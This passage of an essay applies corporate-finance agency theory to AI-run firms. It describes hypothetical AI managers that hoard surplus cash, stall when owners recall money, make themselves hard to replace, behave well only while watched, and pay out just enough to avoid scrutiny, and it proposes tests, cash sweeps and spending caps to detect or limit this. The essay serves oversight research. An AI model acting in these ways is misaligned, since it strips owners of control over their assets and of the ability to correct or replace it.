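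These tests also mostly lack owners who want their money back. The agents in the startup simulation could not pay a dividend, and the lender's finance chief could raise money from shareholders but not return it. The boards in CoffeeBench demanded revenue or income, never cash. The conflict that Jensen described therefore cannot arise, because nobody asks the agents for surplus cash and they have no chance to refuse.

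The threat of bankruptcy may also make a large cash reserve prudent, whatever the AI's goals, as it did for the two finance professionals. Several of the simulations end the run, or set the score to zero, if cash falls too low.

### A test that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would hold the firm and its opportunities fixed and vary the AI's final goal. Every agent would run the same simulated delivery company, with the same good projects in the first two years and few after that. From the third year on, the owners would regularly ask for any money the company did not need. The table compares what two kinds of AI would do with this surplus under four different goals.

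| Goal given to the AI | AI that keeps money only if it serves the goal | AI with a fixed habit of keeping money |
|---|---|---|
| The largest possible bank balance | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| As many deliveries as possible over ten years | Keeps what could pay for more deliveries | Keeps it |
| 1,000 deliveries a month, with no credit for more | Pays it out when asked | Keeps it |
| The owners' wealth, including what they have already received | Pays it out | Keeps it |

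Most existing tests use the first goal, which doesn't distinguish between the two. The second and third goals together would test instrumental convergence. Neither mentions money, so an AI that kept the surplus under the second goal and gave it up under the third would be treating money as a means. The researchers would have to insure the company against interruptions, because otherwise a reserve would be useful under the third goal too.

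An AI that never gets round to paying the owners looks the same as one that refuses, so passivity needs a separate check. In half of the runs, the surplus could stay in the company unless the AI approved a payment, and in the other half it would go to the owners unless the AI stopped it. A passive AI would keep the money only in the first case, while one trying to keep it would also stop the payment in the second.

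To check for forecasting errors, the researchers could tell some of the agents exactly what each project would earn. If an AI overspends only when it relies on its own forecasts, it was overconfident. If it funds bad projects even with the true figures, it either values something about them other than their return or can't use the figures properly.

The hardest case is an AI with an aim that nobody gave it. Under the third and fourth goals, it would hold on to money for no apparent reason, just as an AI with a fixed habit would. But its saving should depend on whether it will still be in charge later. If the researchers announced that a different model would take over next month, and that the two could not communicate, a reserve would be of little use to the outgoing AI. An AI that saved only out of habit would probably keep saving.

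All this would take many more runs than researchers usually pay for. With three runs per condition, as in CoffeeBench, a model that misbehaves in 30% of runs has about a one-in-three chance of not misbehaving in any of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between an AI that keeps the surplus in 20% of runs and one that keeps it in 40%, researchers would need about 80 runs of each. Four goals and two payment rules make eight conditions, or 640 runs for each model tested. A 90-day run of CoffeeBench cost $124 on average, so 640 runs would cost around $79,000. Simulating ten years would cost more, but it is worth paying for because an agent with only a few months left has little reason to build up a reserve.

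## Which warning signs survive the change of motive

Nobody has run that experiment, so the owner of an AI-run firm must still rely on the signs that economists developed for human managers. The table lists the eight signs in order. A sign fails if it no longer helps distinguish a firm that has grown too far from one that has not. It needs rereading if the owner has to look at something different, or draw a different conclusion, when an AI is in charge. It persists if it means much the same whoever runs the firm.

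| Warning sign | What it rests on in a human firm | In an AI-run firm | Possible false alarm | Possible missed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay that rises with size | Managers want money | Fails for the AI, persists for the people who set its objective | A founder whose pay follows growth that also benefits the owners | An AI with a revenue target, supervised by people on fixed salaries |
| Perquisites and outside honours | Managers enjoy comfort and standing | Fails | A large computing bill that the work requires | Almost any AI that expands too far |
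| Takeover defences and investments only the incumbent can manage | Managers want to keep their jobs | Needs rereading: look for records, code and contracts that no other system can use | Software that is complicated because the business is | An AI that keeps control by persuading the owners |
| Signs of overconfidence | Managers trust their own judgement too much | Persists in forecasts, fails in stock options and press portraits | A recession that spoils many sound forecasts | An AI that forecasts accurately but has the wrong aim |
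| Unrelated diversification | Managers want size or safety, and know little about the new industry | Needs rereading: ask what the purchase gives the AI control over | A sound purchase in an industry the AI knows well | An AI that hoards money and buys nothing |
| Retained surplus cash | Managers want power over money and freedom from investors | Needs rereading: look at why the money is there and who can move it | A reserve that the owners asked for | An AI that spends everything on growth |
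| Growth that continues after owners object | Managers put their own wishes first | Persists, and extends to any request the AI does not carry out | Shareholders who want different things | An AI whose advice keeps the owners from objecting |
| Spending that earns less than the cost of capital | The owners lose money, whatever the cause | Persists | Bad luck, or a project that is still young | An AI that keeps surplus money at a fair return |

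Any AI would pass the first two items on an old checklist of warning signs, because no AI draws a salary or orders a company jet. A board would therefore learn nothing about its own AI from those items.

Unrelated diversification is weaker evidence of empire-building by an AI than by a human manager. Jensen expected diversification programmes to lose money more often than takeovers in the same line of business. Unlike the oil executives he studied, however, a single AI model may know as much about retailing as about refining, and it has no career to protect by spreading the firm's risks. Purchases that look sensible may deserve more attention than they used to. If a software firm buys its supplier of computing power or its payment processor, the purchase would not count as unrelated diversification, but it could leave the AI less dependent on outsiders who can restrain it.

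Retained cash changes in the opposite direction. It is a poor sign of empire-building in human firms, because managers who want to expand tend to spend the money and may well have little left. In *Corporate governance and firm cash holdings in the US*, Harford, Mansi and Maxwell (2008) found that American companies with weaker governance held less cash. They measured governance by takeover defences and insider stock ownership. When weakly governed companies did have excess cash, they made more acquisitions and capital investments, and were less profitable. The researchers conclude that weakly controlled managers spend cash quickly rather than hoard it. Gormley and Matsa, however, found that companies held more cash once takeover laws protected their managers.

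Thorstad warns against assuming that an AI would gather resources for later use. If it did, it would probably keep them in a form it could easily redirect, such as cash, so the owners would be more likely to find the surplus in the firm's bank balance than in a string of bad acquisitions.

### Three firms with the same money

A hypothetical example shows how much it matters which kind of sign an owner watches. Three firms each have $100 million in hand and a cost of capital of 10%. Each can invest $40 million in projects that earn 14% a year indefinitely, and the other $60 million only in projects that earn 6%. The first firm has a faithful manager, the second has a manager who wants a larger firm, and the third has an AI that gathers resources as a means to some other end.

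| | Faithful manager | Size-seeking manager | Instrumental accumulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invests at 14% | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Invests at 6% | Nothing | $60 million | Nothing |
| Pays out | $60 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Keeps in flexible assets | Nothing | Nothing | $60 million |
| Worth to the owners today | $116 million | $92 million | $116 million, if they eventually receive it all |
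| Signs of motive | None | Pay, or an objective, that rewards size | None |
| Signs of conduct | None | Expansion with no payout | Retained cash |
| Signs of loss | None | $60 million that earns 6% | None |

The good projects bring in $5.6 million a year, which is worth $5.6 million ÷ 0.10, or $56 million, today. The poor ones bring in $3.6 million a year, which is worth $36 million. The size-seeking manager spent $60 million on the poor projects and so destroyed $24 million of the owners' wealth. The owners would have done better to receive the whole $100 million, even if that meant forgoing the good projects.

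Even this loss is easy to overlook. The size-seeking manager earns 9.2% on the full $100 million, not far below the cost of capital. If the good projects earned 17% instead of 14%, the average would be 10.4%, and the firm would appear to beat its cost of capital while still wasting the same $24 million. To detect the waste, an owner has to look at what the last projects earn, which firms seldom report separately.

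The accumulator's accounts can mislead in the other direction. Suppose its flexible assets are short-term government bonds that pay 4%. The firm then earns $8 million on its $100 million, or 8%, which looks worse than the size-seeking manager's 9.2%. But the bonds carry much less risk than the firm's projects, so their return should be compared with the 4% that the owners could earn on similar bonds themselves, and by that comparison the accumulator has lost them nothing.

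How long this remains true depends on what the firm does with the money. DeAngelo and Karpoff (2026), in *MM, Coase, and Corporate Finance*, explain that a firm can hold on to cash without harming its owners if it invests the cash at a fair return and pays out everything that accumulates. Paying later does not hurt the owners, because $60 million that grows at 10% for five years becomes about $97 million, which is still worth $60 million today. But if the accumulator never pays out the $60 million or its proceeds, the owners have only the $56 million from the good projects.

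Investors who suspected this would mark the shares down before the AI had misspent anything. If they thought there was a one-in-four chance of never seeing the money, they would value it at $45 million, and the firm at $101 million instead of $116 million. The share price could give an early sign of loss, but only if the firm is listed and investors have guessed correctly. The owners could not avoid the loss by selling because, as DeAngelo and Karpoff point out, shares in a firm that will not distribute its full value are worth less to buyers too.

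The cost-of-capital sign misses the accumulator because it tests only how the firm invests. *The irrelevance of the MM dividend irrelevance theorem* (2005) argues that accepting only projects worth more than they cost is not enough to maximise owners' wealth, and that a firm also needs a similar rule for payouts. The accumulator follows the project rule perfectly but has no payout rule.

### Innocent reasons for keeping money

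Retained cash is the only sign in the illustration that identifies the accumulator, and many well-run firms show it too. In July 2004 Microsoft announced that it would distribute $75 billion to its shareholders over four years. According to *Corporate Payout Policy* (DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Skinner, 2008), the company had been stockpiling cash in case it lost its legal disputes, many of which had recently been resolved. A year earlier, an outsider might reasonably have suspected Microsoft's managers of hoarding. They dispelled that suspicion by returning much of the money once the reason for keeping it had gone.

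DeAngelo and colleagues also note that young firms often have more good projects than cash, and should keep what they earn. An AI-run firm could stay in that position for a long time if the AI can find profitable uses for more money than human managers could. But whether the firm has a surplus, by Jensen's definition, then depends on the AI's own estimate of its opportunities. Without an independent estimate, an owner could not tell whether the AI was managing the firm very well or accumulating money and giving plausible reasons for it.

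The owners may also have told the AI to save money. They might want a reserve for a tax bill, or may have scored the AI on its final bank balance, as several of the business simulations do. An AI that saves for these reasons is doing its job, and the owners need only change its instructions. A written record of those instructions would settle many of these cases, especially if the people who gave them have left the firm.

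The AI may instead have failed to use the money. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that AI agents can leave resources idle even when they share evidence that more are available. The agents in the simulated Nepalese town did much the same with their gift. Idle money costs the owners something whatever the cause, but they can address passivity by prompting the AI to act or using a better model. If the AI is accumulating money, the remedy is to take the money out of its reach.

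### Managers who pay out to be left alone

An owner who treats a steady dividend as proof of loyalty could make the opposite mistake. *A Lintner Model of Payout and Managerial Rents* (Lambrecht and Myers, 2010) describes managers who care only about what they can take from the firm in generous salaries, job security or perks. Shareholders can throw them out, but organising a revolt is expensive, so the managers pay out just enough to make one not worth the trouble.

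If a revolt would cost the shareholders a fifth of the firm's value, the managers have to give them four-fifths of its income. On $100 million of income, they pay out $80 million and take $20 million for themselves. To take another $1 million, they have the firm borrow $5 million and pay $4 million of it to the shareholders. Payouts therefore rise in the years when the managers take more, and a shareholder who watched only the dividend would think the firm was doing well.

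The model describes human managers at mature, profitable companies who want a steady income, which an AI would not. But any manager who wants to stay in charge has the same reason to pay out. An AI that was accumulating resources could return most of each year's surplus to the owners and keep the rest as computing capacity or prepaid contracts. It might also return everything for several years if that persuaded the owners to give it a larger budget or stop checking its work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that acquiring resources may provoke responses that reduce their value, and an AI that foresaw this would have reason to wait.

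A payout record is therefore strong evidence only if the AI would have gained by keeping the money and could have got away with it. If the AI paid dividends for three years while the owners reviewed it every month, that shows little about what it will do in the fourth year, after the reviews have stopped. Owners could test the AI by varying how closely they seem to be watching, but a model that suspected a test would behave well in it. The o3 experiments suggest that some models behave according to what they believe about their graders.

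How a firm holds its cash is a further clue. *What determines the composition of a firm's total cash reserves?* finds that companies holding cash mainly for long-term emergencies put more of it into longer-dated securities, which pay more but are harder to sell. At poorly governed companies, managers seem to hold more in very liquid, lower-yielding assets, which would make it easier to spend on projects of their own. An owner could check an AI's reserves in the same way. If the AI says the money is for a lawsuit that will take three years, it has little reason to keep all of it where it can be spent tomorrow. This evidence is only suggestive and comes from human firms, though, and an AI that knew about the check could easily buy longer-dated bonds to pass it.

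### Asking for the money back

In the illustration, the accumulator's flexible assets are also the easiest to return. If the owners asked the size-seeking manager for $60 million, the manager could truthfully answer that the money was tied up in plant. The accumulator could not, so the owners would learn much more from its refusal than from its balance.

Some organisations already give their owners this power. Fama and Jensen (1983) point out that the shareholders of an open-ended mutual fund, and the depositors of a mutual savings bank, can withdraw their money on demand. Fama and Jensen call a withdrawal "a form of partial takeover or liquidation", because it takes assets out of the managers' control. Each person can withdraw without winning a vote or organising anyone else. When a shareholder sells stock in an ordinary company, the shares change hands but the managers keep control of the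 assets.

An AI-run firm could not let every shareholder withdraw at will, because it would have to sell its equipment to pay them. But its owners could reserve the right to call back any cash above an agreed reserve, and occasionally do so without warning. They would then see how much arrived, how long it took, and whether the AI first tried to change their minds. An honest manager might also object, but for a reason the owners can check, such as a large tax payment due the following week, rather than with a general appeal to resilience.

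Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that five of 100 AI-run firms have accumulators in charge. All five hold surplus cash, and so do 30 of the other 95, for innocent reasons. An owner who suspected every firm with surplus cash would be right about 14% of the time. Now suppose that all 35 are asked to hand over the money, and that four of the five accumulators stall, along with three of the 30 innocent firms. An owner who suspected only the seven firms that stalled would be right about 57% of the time, but would miss the accumulator that paid promptly.

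If an AI that accumulates cash always returns it promptly on request, the owners may have little to fear for their cash. The danger is an AI that returns $5 million but would not return $60 million, or one that would stop complying once it expected no further consequences. Owners should therefore sometimes request amounts large enough to matter. Fama and Jensen also warn that a right to withdraw offers little protection against fraud or outright theft, which is why mutual funds still need boards. If the AI reports $60 million that it has already moved elsewhere, the firm cannot return the money.

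The owners can avoid much of this guesswork by having the bank send them everything above the agreed balance each quarter, so that the payment does not depend on the AI's cooperation. They learn less about the AI's motives that way, but their money is safer.

### Growth that serves the stated purpose

Owners can also compare what has grown with what the firm is supposed to do. Suppose a delivery company makes 10% more deliveries than last year and uses 80% more computing power. The extra computing might be a sensible investment in better routes. If so, the AI should be able to forecast what it will achieve and by when, and the owners can compare that forecast with the outcome. If computing power keeps growing for years while deliveries and costs stay the same, that explanation becomes less plausible.

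The comparison also works for firms that shrink. Alfred Sloan, the chairman of General Motors, explained in 1935 that a company doing less business needs less working capital, so it can pay the difference to shareholders. DeAngelo and colleagues quote the remark as an early version of what finance theory later recommended. It suggests that owners could usefully check an AI-run firm when a product line closes or a legal risk passes, because the resources held for it should then become available, as Microsoft's did. If the AI finds a new reason to keep them each time, the owners have stronger grounds for suspicion than any single balance could give them.

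This comparison requires a specific purpose. Owners can measure whether a firm delivers parcels within two days at a profit, but a purpose such as "long-term resilience" would justify almost any reserve. The owners should write down the purpose, and the size of reserve it needs, before the money accumulates, because an AI that drafts both afterwards can make them fit the money already held.

### Whether the firm becomes harder to redirect

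Owners can accept a large firm, even one with a large bank balance, as long as they can still change what it does. The cost of giving the firm a new strategy or a new manager is therefore worth tracking. Suppose an outside estimate puts the cost of handing the business to another AI model at $2 million. Two years later, revenue has risen by a fifth and the estimate is $9 million. Growth alone is unlikely to explain that increase, so the owners should look for other causes. Possible causes include customer records that only the incumbent can use and ten-year supply contracts.

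Owners can use this sign without knowing the AI's motive, because they are in the same position whether or not the AI made itself hard to replace on purpose. The sign does produce false alarms. An honest manager who builds a specialised plant also makes the firm harder to redirect, and specialisation often makes a firm profitable.

It can also miss an accumulator that keeps its assets flexible. On paper, a firm with $60 million in the bank is the easiest of the three to redirect. But only whoever controls the assets can redirect them, so the owners need to know who can move the money, cancel the contracts and close the accounts without the AI's help. They can test this occasionally on a small scale, for example by switching one supplier themselves.

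Owners of a human firm get some of this information without having to seek it. Fama and Jensen describe how managers at every level watch their colleagues, partly because each wants to advance, and how boards draw on what those managers notice. Copies of a single model don't compete for promotion, and they may all miss the same problems. If AI replaces the middle managers, the owners therefore need another source of warnings.

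### Spending caps

All these checks take time, and some identify a problem only after the AI has the money. An owner could instead limit in advance how much the AI can spend. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Capital Budgeting*, work out the best limit for a headquarters that knows very little about the project or the manager.

In their model, headquarters has a sum *K* to invest. The manager privately knows what the project would produce at every level of investment, and gets a private benefit from the project's size. Headquarters knows only that each dollar invested produces at most *Â* dollars in today's money and brings the manager a private benefit worth at most *B* dollars. It doesn't know how likely any value below those limits is. The manager wants the highest total of profit, private benefit and pay.

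Headquarters cannot calculate an expected profit, so it chooses the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between the profit it earns and the profit it could have earned had it known what the project would produce. Maximizing the lowest possible profit would be useless, because the project might produce nothing, and the safest policy would then be never to invest.

Suppose first that headquarters can't pay the manager for restraint. Hu and colleagues prove that a simple spending cap *k* is then as good as any other restriction on what the manager may invest. If the project is excellent, every dollar that the cap rules out forgoes a profit of *α* = *Â* − 1. If the project is poor and the manager wants size, every dollar that the cap allows can lose up to *β*, which is *B* or 1, whichever is smaller (nobody can lose more than the whole dollar). The largest possible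 regret is therefore the greater of *α*(*K* − *k*) and *βk*. Raising the cap reduces one and increases the other, so the best cap makes them equal:

*k* = *αK* / (*α* + *β*)

If there is $100 million to invest, and each dollar invested produces at most $2 and a private benefit of at most $1, then *α* and *β* both equal 1. The best cap and headquarters' maximum regret are both $50 million.

Paying the manager to hold back can improve on this. The best contract pays the most for investing nothing, less as investment rises, and nothing at the cap. A manager with a poor project would rather keep the pay than expand, while a manager with an excellent one gives up the pay because the project is worth more. Headquarters can therefore trust the manager with more money. In the same example, the cap rises to about $65 million and the largest regret, including the pay, falls to about $35 million. But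 restraint can be expensive when headquarters knows so little, and the manager would receive about $20 million for investing nothing.

Payment stops helping once *B* reaches *Â* or 2, whichever is smaller. One reason is that headquarters can no longer tell an honest manager with an excellent project from an empire-builder with a worthless one. When *Â* is 2, the honest manager gains $1 of profit on each dollar invested. The empire-builder loses the dollar but gets a private benefit of $2, and so also comes out $1 ahead. Both respond identically to any payment, so a payment that discourages the empire-builder discourages the honest manager just as much.

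The other reason is cost. When *B* is at least 2, a manager with a worthless project gives up at least $1 for every dollar left uninvested, even after counting the loss avoided. Headquarters would have to pay at least $1 to save $1, so it does better with the cap alone, which in the example is again $50 million. Paying only after seeing what the project has earned helps a little when the bias is weaker, but it cuts the largest regret by at most a ninth compared with the best contract based on investment alone. It doesn't cut that regret at all when *B* is 2 or more.

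### A cap on a manager that pay does not move

An AI that has no use for money behaves as though every payment were zero, so the version of the model without payment applies. The lack of a salary removes one reason for empire-building, but it also removes a remedy, which leaves the owner of a mildly biased AI worse off. With a human manager in the example, the owner could offer pay, raise the cap to $65 million and limit the regret to $35 million. With the AI, both figures go back to $50 million.

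However, the cap has an advantage when an AI's aims are unknown. Once *B* reaches 1, the best cap stops changing, because the worst case is already a project that loses everything. The owner does not need to know how strongly the AI wants to expand, or why. The cap also limits the damage if the AI honestly overestimates its projects.

For the three firms, the formula gives a fairly strict cap. Their best projects earn 14% against a cost of capital of 10%, so each dollar invested produces at most $1.40 in today's money and *α* is 0.4. If *β* is 1, the best cap is about $29 million. It would stop the manager from making about $11 million of good investments and cost the owners about $4.6 million, much less than the $24 million the size-seeking manager destroyed. An owner who knew that exactly $40 million of the projects were good would set the cap there and lose nothing, but the model is meant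 for owners who don't know.

The spending cap has almost no effect on the accumulator. Hu and colleagues assume that headquarters keeps whatever the manager does not invest, but in an AI-run firm the unspent money may stay in an account that the AI controls. An accumulator with a $40 million cap would invest $40 million and keep $60 million, as it did without one. A spending cap therefore needs to be combined with a limit on retained cash, such as the quarterly transfer to the owners.

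Owners could try rewarding the AI with something other than money, such as extra points on its score for every dollar it leaves unspent. Extra points would influence only an AI that pursues its score, and the owners of such an AI could more simply correct the score to count their wealth in full. Computing power might influence an AI that is really pursuing something else, because an accumulator could use it. But an AI that valued a dollar under its own control as much as the owners valued theirs would give up each dollar only for at least a dollar's worth of computing. The owners would then gain nothing from the bargain, like a headquarters facing a strongly biased manager.

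The formula also requires the owners to know how good a project could be. If they believed the best project would produce $3 for each dollar instead of $2, the cap in the earlier example would rise from $50 million to about $67 million. An AI that wanted a bigger budget would have reason to encourage that belief, so the estimate should come from someone else.

Hard caps have a drawback even when owners set them well. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that managers who have used up their budgets stop spending until the next budget begins, whatever opportunities arise. They also discuss an older, more flexible model by Harris and Raviv, in which the manager can ask for more than the limit, but a request may trigger a costly audit of the project. This arrangement may suit an AI-run firm better, because the AI can document a proposal in great detail and the auditor only has to judge whether the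 project is worth the money, which is easier than judging what the AI wants. The auditor would have to be independent of the AI, in keeping with Fama and Jensen's principle that whoever proposes a decision should not also approve it.
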